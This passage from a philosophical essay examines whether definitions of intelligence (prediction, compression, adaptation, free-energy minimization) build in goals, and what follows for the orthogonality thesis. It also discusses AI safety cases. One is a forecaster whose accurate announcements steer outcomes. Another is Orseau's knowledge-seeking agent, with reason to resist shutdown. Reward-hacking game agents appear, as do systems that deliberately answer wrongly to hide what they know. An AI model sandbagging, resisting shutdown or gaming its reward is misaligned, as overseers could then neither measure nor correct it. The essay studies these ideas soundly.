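The result has limits, though. An agent that is optimal only at goals one step away need not contain any model, and Richens and colleagues construct one that would be optimal whatever the transition probabilities were. The result also doesn't cover an agent that pursues a single long-term goal, because the proof works by giving the agent different goals and seeing what it does. Agents may also be ignorant of rare events. If P is one in a million and δ is again 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.0001, a hundred times P, even for goals of depth 200. That error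 could matter a great deal to someone who insures against such events.

The theorem also assumes a list of states, and it doesn't show that the agent must be able to predict anything the list leaves out. A robot that can reach any room in a building in any order needs to know which doors stick, but not what paintings hang on the walls. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise allows that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

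### What trained models have learned

Trained language models can help to show whether better prediction goes with wider ability in practice, and evidence from 2024 suggested a close link. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character various models needed to encode text, and compared this with the models' scores on standard tests. The correlations were −0.881 for HellaSwag, which tests common sense, −0.951 for the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and −0.890 for the exam questions of MMLU. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lay on a straight falling line. They called the relation "a universal principle".

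Later work has made this relation look less universal. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated programming as just another kind of language, and finds that the relation for code is logarithmic rather than linear. A logarithmic curve still ranks the models in the same order as their compression does. But the correlations don't establish that compression explains the scores. Models with more data and computing power tend to improve at most things at once, so almost any sensible measure would have ranked them in much the same order.

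Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models' scores on MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, correlated more strongly with compression of textbooks (−0.930) than with compression of ordinary web text (−0.890). Someone who cares about exam questions should therefore rank models by how well they compress textbooks, and someone who cares about another subject should use a different text. The difference was small for these models, as one would expect if the ranking is roughly but not completely goal-neutral.

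A better test is to take a model that predicts one thing almost perfectly and see what else it can do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million sequences to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

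They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have predicted the force easily, because it depends only on the masses and the distance, but the predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions, and got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

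Vafa and colleagues got similar results with the board game Othello. The models had learned to predict moves from game records, and about 90% of their top predictions were legal. The researchers then trained them on small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces, to test whether they treated identical positions alike and different positions differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, the same as a transformer that had not been trained on game records. For telling different positions apart, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the other transformer.

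When Vafa and colleagues had one model reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the legal moves right. It had apparently kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost much of the rest.

These results don't contradict Hutter's theorem, which is about people who use forecasts of the same sequence for different purposes. The transformer's forecasts of a planet's position are useful both to an astronomer who wants to photograph it and to a pilot who wants to avoid it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model can also answer questions about the force on the planet. A prediction score can therefore be nearly neutral between goals that require the same forecasts, yet depend strongly on the goal when people want answers to different questions.

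A defender can reply that this transformer was just a limited learner. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the experiment and attributes much of the outcome to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model that affect how it generalizes beyond its data. When the model could see only the recent past, it came to represent Newtonian forces, so the failure was not inevitable. But this is also some evidence against using accuracy alone as the standard, because predictors that score equally well on orbits can differ in what else they have learned.

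Compression has the same weakness. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that even an ordinary .zip program is sensitive to some structure in a file, and that the amount of compression doesn't determine what has been understood. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws describe the orbits of the planets about equally briefly. Newton's laws give a much shorter description if the data also include tides, cannonballs and the moons of Jupiter, because one short theory covers them all. The natural remedy is to test a predictor on as many kinds of data as possible. Somebody still has to choose the data and their proportions, but the more varied the data are, the fewer goals a high score would be useless for.

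## Does a system that only predicts have a goal of its own?

People can score a weather model by its accuracy even though the model does nothing to make itself accurate. It is harder to judge whether animals aim at accuracy, because they act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that everything an animal does, including perceiving, learning and moving, serves to keep its sensations close to what it expects. If he is right, accurate prediction is an aim that animals pursue as well as a standard that observers apply to them.

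### Friston's proposal and the dark room

Friston's measure is surprise, in a technical sense that differs from the feeling. The surprise of a sensation s for an organism with the model m is:

surprise = −ln P(s | m)

Surprise, in Friston's sense, is the same as a forecaster's logarithmic loss. An organism can't usually calculate its surprise directly, so Friston supposes that it reduces a related quantity, free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do so by changing its expectations or by changing what it senses. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can accept that it is cold or turn on the heating.

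Critics objected that a creature that only minimizes surprise ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected ever happens in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If an animal's expectations only record how often it has had each sensation, the best way to reduce surprise is to shut out sensation altogether. If the animal can have any expectations at all, whatever it does reduces surprise under some set of them, and the hypothesis that animals minimize surprise is true by definition.

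Friston answers that unvarying sensations can be more surprising than varied ones. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to being hungry. If the animal stays in the dark room, it will certainly be hungry, but if it forages, it will be fed 70 per cent of the time.

| | Entropy of what it senses | Average surprise, given its model |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 0 | 4.61 |
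| Go out and forage | 0.61 | 1.39 |

A dark room suits an animal that minimizes entropy, but not one that minimizes surprise and doesn't expect to be in the dark. An animal that expects darkness might stay, and Friston points out that some species do live in caves.

The behaviour of a system that minimizes surprise depends on how it assigns probabilities. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edges more sharply. Another does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, because the flag's pattern fits its expectations about neighbouring pixels. The fourth infers that the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four reduce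 their surprise, so we can judge which behaved well only by a further goal, that of filming the match.

Clark thinks that natural selection would narrow the choice, because robots with unsuitable expectations would not last. But he asks Friston what determines which job we assess the robots on, and for how long. Friston replies that the job is "to minimize free-energy over time, nothing more, and nothing less", and that whatever keeps its free energy low lasts longer. He accepts that this is a tautology like the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive, and says that free energy, like fitness, only describes the living things that exist.

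This reply makes survival the standard of success, and survival is a problematic measure of intelligence. Clark doubts that anyone could say which of the many animals in a wood is optimal. Friston thinks one could rank them by average surprise, at least in principle. Such a ranking might well put a long-lived snail above a fox. This counts against using Friston's principle as a definition of intelligence, though not against his biology, since he was not trying to measure intelligence.

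### Goals written as predictions

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that appealing to hunger doesn't explain why a person would leave the room, because hunger is highly predictable. A person lying in the dark could foresee without error that she will get hungrier and then die. To explain why she leaves, Friston has to say that she has expectations about herself, such as that she doesn't linger in dark rooms.

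Sun and Firestone compare this with an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves though nobody rewards them for it, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything. Similarly, if we dance because we predict that we won't stand still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory.

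Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms need optimistic predictions, which come true because the organisms act on them. For example, the body keeps expecting enough glucose during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Expectations differ in "precision", roughly how confident the organism is in them, and the most precise ones resist contrary evidence. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may work hard to live up to that expectation. If she then finds that she isn't very good and lowers her expectations, something like a goal has turned into something like a belief. On this account, goals and predictions are not essentially different.

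The critic of goal-free definitions can accept most of this, because the figure of 0.99 does behave like a goal. Suppose a famine reduces the animal's chance of finding food to 0.2. If the animal lowered its expected probability of being fed to 0.2 as well, as an honest forecaster would, its average surprise would be 0.22 in the dark room and 0.50 outside, so it would stay in the room and starve. If it keeps expecting to be fed with a probability of 0.99, its average surprise is 4.61 in the room and 3.69 outside, so it goes on looking for food and tries new places when the old ones run out. The animal therefore steers toward being fed as circumstances change, but only because it does not revise its "prediction" to fit the evidence.

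Natural selection can supply an organism's expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of beliefs that an organism might have from birth. Outside the theory of free energy minimization, most people would call these aversions preferences.

Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that optimism reintroduces desires. To be optimistic is to predict what one wants, so a hermit might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast with friends. They also imagine a room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else would keep the body in its expected state, where few people would choose to stay.

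Their other example is a woman who knows herself well enough to predict that she will drink too much tonight. If people act to make their predictions come true, this prediction should make her drink. Instead, she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her.

Active-inference models, which develop Friston's proposal, can handle this case by using two sets of probabilities. One is a forecast Q of the outcomes o that would follow from each plan, and the other is a fixed distribution P over outcomes, which expresses preferences. In one common version, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of:

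G = average of −ln P(o) under Q − expected information gain

Suppose the woman forecasts a 0.8 chance of drinking too much if she takes a full wallet and 0.3 if she takes little cash, and her preferences assign that outcome a probability of 0.05. Leaving out the information gain, G is 2.41 with the full wallet and 0.93 with little cash, so she takes little cash. Her pessimistic forecast now leads her to prevent what she forecasts. But Q is what people ordinarily call a belief, and P functions as a desire.

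*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes how an agent that minimizes free energy without prior preferences only makes its beliefs about the world fit the facts. If the agent has prior preferences, it also seeks the outcomes it prefers. In these models, then, the goal comes from the preferences rather than from reducing error.

### Can any preference be written as a prior?

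The exponential formula that turned a wish for a room at 20 degrees into a code also turns an animal's preferences into expectations. If the animal values being fed 4.6 units more than being hungry, the formula gives odds of about 99 to 1, as in the dark-room example. A modeller could also recover the values from the probabilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

Defenders of active inference also appeal to a more general result, the complete-class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior probabilities, or a limit of such rules. So if someone's behaviour is admissible, some prior beliefs would make it optimal.

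A preference can pass for a belief because the two enter a decision only as a product:

expected loss of action a = Σ P(s) × L(s, a), summed over all states s

Alice, for example, loses 3 if she gets caught in the rain without her umbrella and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.45, she expects to lose 1.35 without the umbrella and 1.10 with it, so she takes it. Bob minds the two mistakes equally but thinks the chance of rain is about 0.55, so he takes his umbrella too. Any new evidence they share multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor for both of them, so they will always make the same decision. Someone who saw only their decisions could not tell whether Bob dislikes getting wet or overestimates the chance of rain.

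But if a colleague offers Alice and Bob an even bet that it will rain, Bob will take it and Alice won't. If the true chance is 0.45, Bob will tend to lose money because his belief is wrong, whereas Alice's belief is right and she just dislikes getting wet. The theorem shows that we can describe a preference as a belief for one kind of decision, but not that a preference is a belief.

The philosopher Colin Klein makes a related point in a comment on the dispute. Two grammars can generate the same sentences, but at most one describes how speakers produce them. In the same way, a theory that writes every goal as a prediction could fit all of a person's behaviour and still be wrong about how the brain produces it.

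### Precedents in place of goals

A proposal known as Algorithmic Common Intelligence, or ACI, also draws on Friston's work but tries to do without goals. It defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of the right thing to do, much as a common-law court follows earlier decisions. If A is the record of right actions so far and B is a possible continuation, then:

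P(B is right, given A) = M(B | A)

M is Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours continuations that short programs would produce. An action is right to the extent that the examples predict it. ACI's answer to the dark-room problem is that all of an animal's ancestors got out of places where they would have starved, at least until they had reproduced, so the record predicts that the animal will get out too.

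Following examples has an advantage over maximizing. A machine that maximized the number of chairs might use every tree it could reach, but an apprentice who copies a careful carpenter won't cut down a forest, because the carpenter's examples include nothing like that.

But the examples have to be right. Suppose a learner driver watches an instructor who stalls at the same junction every day. From that record, the learner will predict another stall and copy it, unless somebody has removed the stalls. Whoever removes them needs a standard for good driving. Similarly, a collection of chess moves that contains only the winners' moves has the goal of winning built into it, even if winning is not recorded anywhere in the collection.

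For living things, ACI relies on survival because, the argument goes, an ancestor's line would have ended if it had done the wrong thing. But many ancestors made mistakes, such as drinking foul water or quarrelling with useful neighbours, and still had children. Their survival shows only that what they did was not fatal before they could reproduce. Relying on survival also makes it the standard again, so ACI does not avoid the problems of defining intelligence by adaptation.

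Even with good examples, it may be unclear what counts as "the same thing". If abc becomes abd, most people would change ijk to ijl, but ijd also follows the example if the rule is to replace the last letter with d. The universal prior gives more weight to the shorter program, which is again closer to a bet than to a goal.

An ACI system could still have goals of its own. If it has learned from many escapes and finds the door of the dark room locked, it should try the window, a different means to the same end. The proposal allows for this because it treats goal-directed parts as components of a larger system that follows precedent. It changes where goals come from, which matters for safety.

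### Acting only to learn

Another reply to Sun and Firestone appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to avoid error in the long run must first learn about the world, so it should leave the dark room even if this increases its errors for a while. The information gain term in the formula for G has this effect because it lowers the score of plans from which the agent expects to learn more. Seth and colleagues stress that this term follows from the mathematics and is not an extra assumption.

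Sun and Firestone answer that nobody has specified how long the agent's horizon is. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, which can't be a way to improve predictions later in life. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. An artificial agent, though, could be motivated by curiosity alone.

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed an agent of this kind in "Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents" (2011). Like AIXI, it starts with a weighted class of possible environments and plans ahead, but it receives no external reward. It values an observation more the less probable it was, because improbable observations rule out more hypotheses. This works if the environment contains no real randomness, as Orseau assumed. In a random environment, the agent would value tosses of a fair coin forever,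 since each outcome has a probability of only one half. In a 2013 paper, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter therefore based an observation's value on how much it changes the agent's beliefs.

For example, suppose the agent has a fair coin and a trick coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first toss of either coin has a surprise of 1 bit. Tossing the trick coin once shows the agent which kind it is, so the agent gains 1 bit of information and does not need to toss it again. The agent learns nothing from tossing the fair coin, and under the later measure it has no reason to do so.

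Seeking knowledge is different from trying to predict accurately. In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined an agent that can use a box to rewrite its own observations. They argued that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use the box to feed itself observations that are easy to predict, which is a version of the dark room. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

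Orseau's agent has a goal by any of the stricter tests. It varies its actions to get information, it would change its plan if someone hid the interesting objects, and it would have a reason to resist being switched off before it had finished learning. It might also open a flask of a dangerous virus to see what would happen. It has this goal because its designer made it choose actions to gain knowledge. A forecaster that receives the same observations without choosing them could have equally accurate beliefs and no such goal.

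### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster who only makes forecasts still chooses what to say, and that choice can affect what happens. Sutton says next-token prediction isn't a goal, since it doesn't change the world. That reason doesn't apply to a published forecast about a bank, which can change how the bank fares. "Performative Prediction" (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of such cases.

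Suppose each bank in a group would have a 30 per cent chance of failing within the year if a trusted forecaster called failure impossible. For every 10 percentage points she adds to her forecast, enough frightened depositors withdraw their money to raise that chance by 6 points. If she announces a probability q, the true probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.6q.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability of failure | Expected Brier loss |
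|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only a forecast of 0.75 is correct once she has announced it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. She can approach it by setting each year's forecast to the failure rate she saw the year before. If she starts at 0.30, she moves to 0.48, then 0.59, then 0.65, and so on toward 0.75. But she would get the lowest loss by announcing that failure is certain, a forecast Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum. That forecast is too high, because the banks then fail only 90 per cent of the time, but it scores better than 0.75 because announcing it makes the outcome easier to predict.

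A company that kept whichever forecasting program had the best record after release would therefore favour programs whose forecasts cause bank failures, even if nobody at the company wanted this and the program had nothing like a wish for banks to fail. Selection for accuracy would have given the program the function of causing failures, and a program sophisticated enough to adjust its announcements to the mood of depositors would be steering toward them. Weather forecasting carries no such risk because forecasts don't affect the weather. The risk depends on whether the forecast can influence the outcome and whether the people or procedures that select the forecaster reward it for doing so, not on the choice of loss function.

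### Can a predictor be kept free of aims?

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing any outcome in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training can produce such a system. They distinguish a system that honestly predicts what agents do from an agent that makes predictions to influence events.

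People's writing is full of goals, so a model that learns to imitate it may acquire something like a drive for self-preservation. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would label the training data. The sentence "I must not be switched off" would appear as something a certain author wrote on a certain date, rather than as text to continue. The model, which they call the Predictor, would then be trained to explain why somebody would write the sentence, not to assert it. They specify what this labelling must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

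The bank example shows the other danger. Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of releasing a prediction may not influence which version of the Predictor the training selects. Developers may not even use the errors that saved versions make after release to choose between them. They can record what happened and include it in the data for a later model, like any other observation.

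An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy alone doesn't rule out a goal. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The chance that it moves right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor that announced 3/4 when the marker was left of position 5 and 1/4 when it was right of it would steer the marker toward 5 without ever making a false forecast. By the test of steering toward an outcome, it would have a goal of its own.

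The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so the Predictor must give moving right at position 3 the same probability as moving left at position −3. The Predictor that pulls toward 5 fails because it gives these moves probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. But a Predictor that pulls the marker toward 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image, an exception that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse.

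Their main theorem concerns the training process. It defines a dangerous Predictor as one whose use would raise the risk of some specified harm above a limit, even with a guardrail that withholds predictions it judges risky. Bengio and colleagues then group Predictors by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, then:

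probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short, and the usefulness of the bound depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it on their own.

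Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 replies to each. If each miss had a one in a hundred chance and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a good deal, because a Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might miss most of those dangers through that single mistake, and the chance of one mistake could be nearer one in a hundred. They exclude harm from honest errors that aren't coordinated, but it can be hard to distinguish coordinated errors from one error repeated 10,000 times.

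The case for a small C is that no training signal would lead to dangerous Predictors. A critic can reply that a system might develop inner aims because they help it predict, even if nobody rewards their consequences. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a system would have to keep making false safety judgements, which training penalizes as errors. This answer seems fair where training checks the relevant judgements, but it is weaker where making a false forecast causes it to come true or where nobody can find out the answer. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so its explanations might not reveal an aim.

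Even if all this succeeds and the Predictor has no goals, someone could still build a goal-directed system from it. A chess commentator could predict a grandmaster's every move without caring who wins, but anyone who played the moves she predicted would be playing to win. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their guarantees cover only the Predictor. They would put any goals in ordinary program code around it, where people can inspect them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes a software patch and the Predictor forecasts its likely effects. The surrounding system allows the patch only if the predicted risks are below limits that people have set.

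People's goals also enter when a forecast would change the outcome. If announcing that a bank is sound would keep it sound, and announcing that it will fail would make it fail, accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have the surrounding code choose by explicit criteria, such as which forecast carries less risk of harm. This seems sensible, but it means the system as a whole pursues an outcome, although the Predictor doesn't.

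The part of a predictive system that gathers information may be the hardest to keep free of aims. Critics argue that a useful AI system has to run experiments, search databases and ask questions, and that a passive predictor would lose out to rivals that do. Bengio and colleagues answer that a separate component can choose such actions, provided that it is judged by how much it improves predictions, not by its effects on the world. But that component would still have much the same aim as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, even if the Predictor it serves has no aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues limit it to actions that reduce error on the question at hand, which should make it less likely to open the flask.

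## What follows for the orthogonality thesis?

Whether the orthogonality thesis is true depends partly on what "intelligence" means. A definition can rule out a final goal without mentioning it if no system with that goal could do well by the definition's standard of success.

### The thesis under each definition

Suppose engineers build two space probes with the same navigation software. One has to bring back a sample, and the other has to crash into an asteroid. Both must navigate millions of kilometres and correct their course when a thruster fails. If intelligence is adaptation, and adaptation means staying in existence, the first probe is more intelligent than the second, although they differ only in their goals. By this definition, a system whose goal is its own destruction counts as less intelligent however well it plans, so the orthogonality thesis is false for that goal.

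The definition still allows most other goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an artificial mind whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Such a mind could be very good at surviving, since it would have to exist to finish counting. If the standard is the number of descendants, the definition excludes more goals, including the goal of having no children.

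On Di Paolo's later account, in which living things act to keep themselves alive, self-preservation is the organism's own goal as well as the standard. All intelligent systems would then share this goal, though they could have others. Sternberg's definition excludes far more, since people whose aims conflict with the common good can't show adaptive intelligence in his sense. Wang's excludes very little, because he doesn't say which goals a system must have.

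If intelligence is defined as prediction, the orthogonality thesis has to exclude goals that require predicting badly. Few goals do, since even a gambler who wants to lose needs to know which horses are slow. The clear exception is the goal of being bad at prediction in general.

A system's goals also affect what it learns, so its level of intelligence can depend on which data the tester chooses. Defining intelligence as compression gives much the same result as defining it as prediction. A program whose goal was to make its archives as long as possible would come last in the Hutter Prize, even if it could have found the shortest archive. But few other goals require long archives.

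Bostrom's own definition rules out almost no goals. He takes intelligence to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which a planner can use for any goal. He admits a few limits. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Legg and Hutter's formula seems just as accommodating, since it adds up results over a vast range of environments and the reward can depend on anything. But the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, and Legg and Hutter concede that "in a sense its goal is fixed". In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Someone who always guesses one head wins half the time, and someone who guesses at random wins a third of the time. If a player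 understands the odds but wants to lose, they will always guess none or two and win only a quarter of the time. By this standard, that player does worse than someone who knows nothing about coins.

| Definition of intelligence | Standard of success | Sense in which it presupposes a goal | Final goals that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation as survival | Staying in existence | A standard, and a function where natural selection shaped the system | All except those that require self-destruction |
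| Adaptation as self-maintenance (Di Paolo) | Acting to stay alive | The system's own goal | Any that it can combine with staying alive |
| Adaptation with insufficient resources (Wang) | Getting better at reaching its goals | The system's own goals, which the definition leaves unspecified | Nearly all |
| Adaptive intelligence (Sternberg) | Serving the common good | A standard | Those compatible with the common good |
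| Prediction | Accuracy under a loss function | A standard, and a function where people trained the system to predict | All except those that require predicting badly |
| Compression | Description length | A standard, and a function where people built the system to compress | All except those that require compressing badly |
| Means-ends reasoning (Bostrom) | Reaching the system's goals | The system's own goal, whatever it is | Nearly all |
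| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Total reward | In effect, the system's own goal | In a narrow sense only reward, though anything can earn it |

### Does intelligence carry its own ends?

The objection that every definition of intelligence contains a hidden goal does not refute the orthogonality thesis if intelligence is defined as prediction or compression. A critic who concludes from it that an intelligent system can't have just any final goal is confusing a standard of success with a goal of the system's own. Even a system that has to aim at the standard may do so only as a means, as a poker player tries to predict her opponents' hands in order to win their money.

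*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to reach the critic's conclusion. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore considers separating intelligence from values convenient for mathematics but "biologically, psychologically and practically highly unrealistic".

The biological point seems correct. A squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts and pays little attention to much else. But it follows only that evolved minds have some values, and a fox's values differ from a squirrel's. Bostrom can accept this, since he expects an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and offspring because it evolved. He claims that an artificial mind need not care about any of them. If engineers made machines by a process much like evolution, the machines they built might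 well have values like ours, but this wouldn't settle which machines are possible.

Some definitions of intelligence exclude certain goals, but this makes little practical difference. Sternberg can deny that a brilliant swindler has adaptive intelligence, but that doesn't make the swindler any less able to defraud people. The philosopher Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), thinks "efficiency" would be a better word for what the thesis is about, by which he means the ability to achieve goals in varied situations.

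According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), a real refutation of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system can have or learn certain problem-solving abilities only if it has specific final goals. For example, perhaps nothing learns enough about the world unless it values knowledge for its own sake. If so, every very intelligent system would be curious, and the thesis would be false for a mind that cared only about paperclips, though still true for a curious mind that also cared about them.

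Dung thinks current AI research gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on particular goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. Some programs that learned to play video games collected points by going round in circles forever, which nobody wanted. But he leaves open whether developers could also teach a wide range of complex real-world abilities with almost any reward.

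He also points out that this evidence may not extend to systems that learn only from examples with right answers. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that such systems can't have goals. A pure predictor learns this way, so Butlin's argument matters to anyone who defines intelligence as prediction. If he is right, a predictor could be extremely intelligent and have no final goal, so intelligence alone would not give a system final goals.

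### Measuring a system that wants to fail

Someone else might conclude that the dependence on a standard leaves the thesis untouched, because a standard of measurement is not a goal. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view of goals in general, claiming to measure "the computational capacity that enables goal-achievement, without requiring goals to be specified".

This is nearly right, but the thesis is about levels of intelligence, and the measure assigns those levels. If having a certain goal lowers a system's score, then the goal and the level are not independent by that measure, even though the system never adopted the measure as its aim. The player who wanted to lose the coins had this problem. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* describes people as judging intelligence partly by how many different, correct responses a system gives, and a system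 might have reasons to give incorrect ones.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor discussed this difficulty for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the ones people intended. She observed that an accuracy test would rate a system that deliberately answers wrongly as unintelligent. On a hundred yes-or-no questions, such a system would score 0 if it knew every answer, while someone guessing would score about 50. A tester could notice the unusually low score and reverse the answers.

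With four possible answers to each question, reversing a system's answers is no longer enough to recover what it knows. A system that knows everything can score 0, but so can one that knows much less, only a single wrong answer to each question. A system with the goal of seeming ignorant could score 25, like a guesser, and we couldn't tell from its score what it knew.

Taylor made the same complaint about any fixed goal. She wrote that it would be foolish to call a machine that maximizes paperclips unintelligent because it makes so few staples. Her own measure relies on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, that some things are useful for almost any final goal. For example, machines that make paperclips and machines that make staples both need energy. She roughly defined an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such convergent instrumental goals. She included "tends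 to" so that an agent with a good strategy isn't marked down for bad luck.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains convergence more cautiously. It takes the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal to mean that agents with most possible final goals tend by default, in a certain sense, to seek power, at least if they are good at choosing means to their ends. The qualifications "most" and "default" therefore apply to Taylor's measure too.

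Suppose three machines can each double their energy supply every day by putting all of it into building generators. The first aims to have as many paperclips as possible in ten days, the second aims to have as many staples as possible in ten days, and the third aims only to have as many paperclips as possible today. The first two will invest for ten days and end up with 1,024 times the energy they started with, while the third will use all its energy at once. Taylor's measure ranks the first two equally, which seems right. A test that counted only paperclips or only staples would not.

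It also ranks the third far below them, although that agent made no mistake and would have invested if it had wanted paperclips next week. Taylor accepts that very impatient agents will usually count as relatively unintelligent, as will an agent trying to die as soon as possible. The asteroid probe would also rank low. She thinks Bostrom would agree that such goals are exceptions to the thesis.

A less obvious exception is a goal that makes an agent unusually intelligent. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in particular patterns. One of them wants a pattern that is, unknown to it, a working quantum computer. It will acquire far more computing power than the others because of what it wants. If many goals were like this, intelligence by her measure would correlate with final goals, though high intelligence might still be possible with nearly all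 of them.

Taylor's measure is also of little use when a system has no time to accumulate anything, as in an exam with one question. She thinks longer undertakings, such as inventing a technology, matter more. That is reasonable if one is worried about what powerful systems might do, but her measure still does not score the system that answers wrongly.

A tester could try to find out what that system would answer if it wanted to be right. Legg and Hutter's rewards work only on something that wants what the tester can offer. With anything else, the tester would have to find the ability another way, perhaps by examining how the system works or watching what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it. But if "level of intelligence" means ability, the system that answers wrongly is as intelligent as an honest system with the same knowledge, and the choice of measure doesn't affect the thesis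 in this case. If the phrase means the score on a test, a system whose goal is opposed to the test can't have a high level of intelligence.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

Definitions that mention goals raise the opposite worry, that the thesis is trivial. If being intelligent means being good at reaching whatever goals one has, it is unsurprising that intelligence doesn't determine those goals.

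Bostrom's discussion of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much the thesis depends on his definition of intelligence. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, since he could be flawless at planning to get what he prefers. On this definition, a system's goals don't count against its intelligence, however odd they are.

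Armstrong agrees that the thesis would be "trivially true" of a machine in which a separate component scored possible outcomes and the rest only looked for actions with high scores. Engineers could replace the scoring component with any other. But many systems, including neural networks and people, have no such component.

A definition also can't show that anything satisfies it. The definition of fluency as the ability to speak a language easily applies to any language, but some invented languages might be too hard for anyone to learn. Similarly, Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves the final goal open, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent system with a given goal could exist or that anybody could build one.

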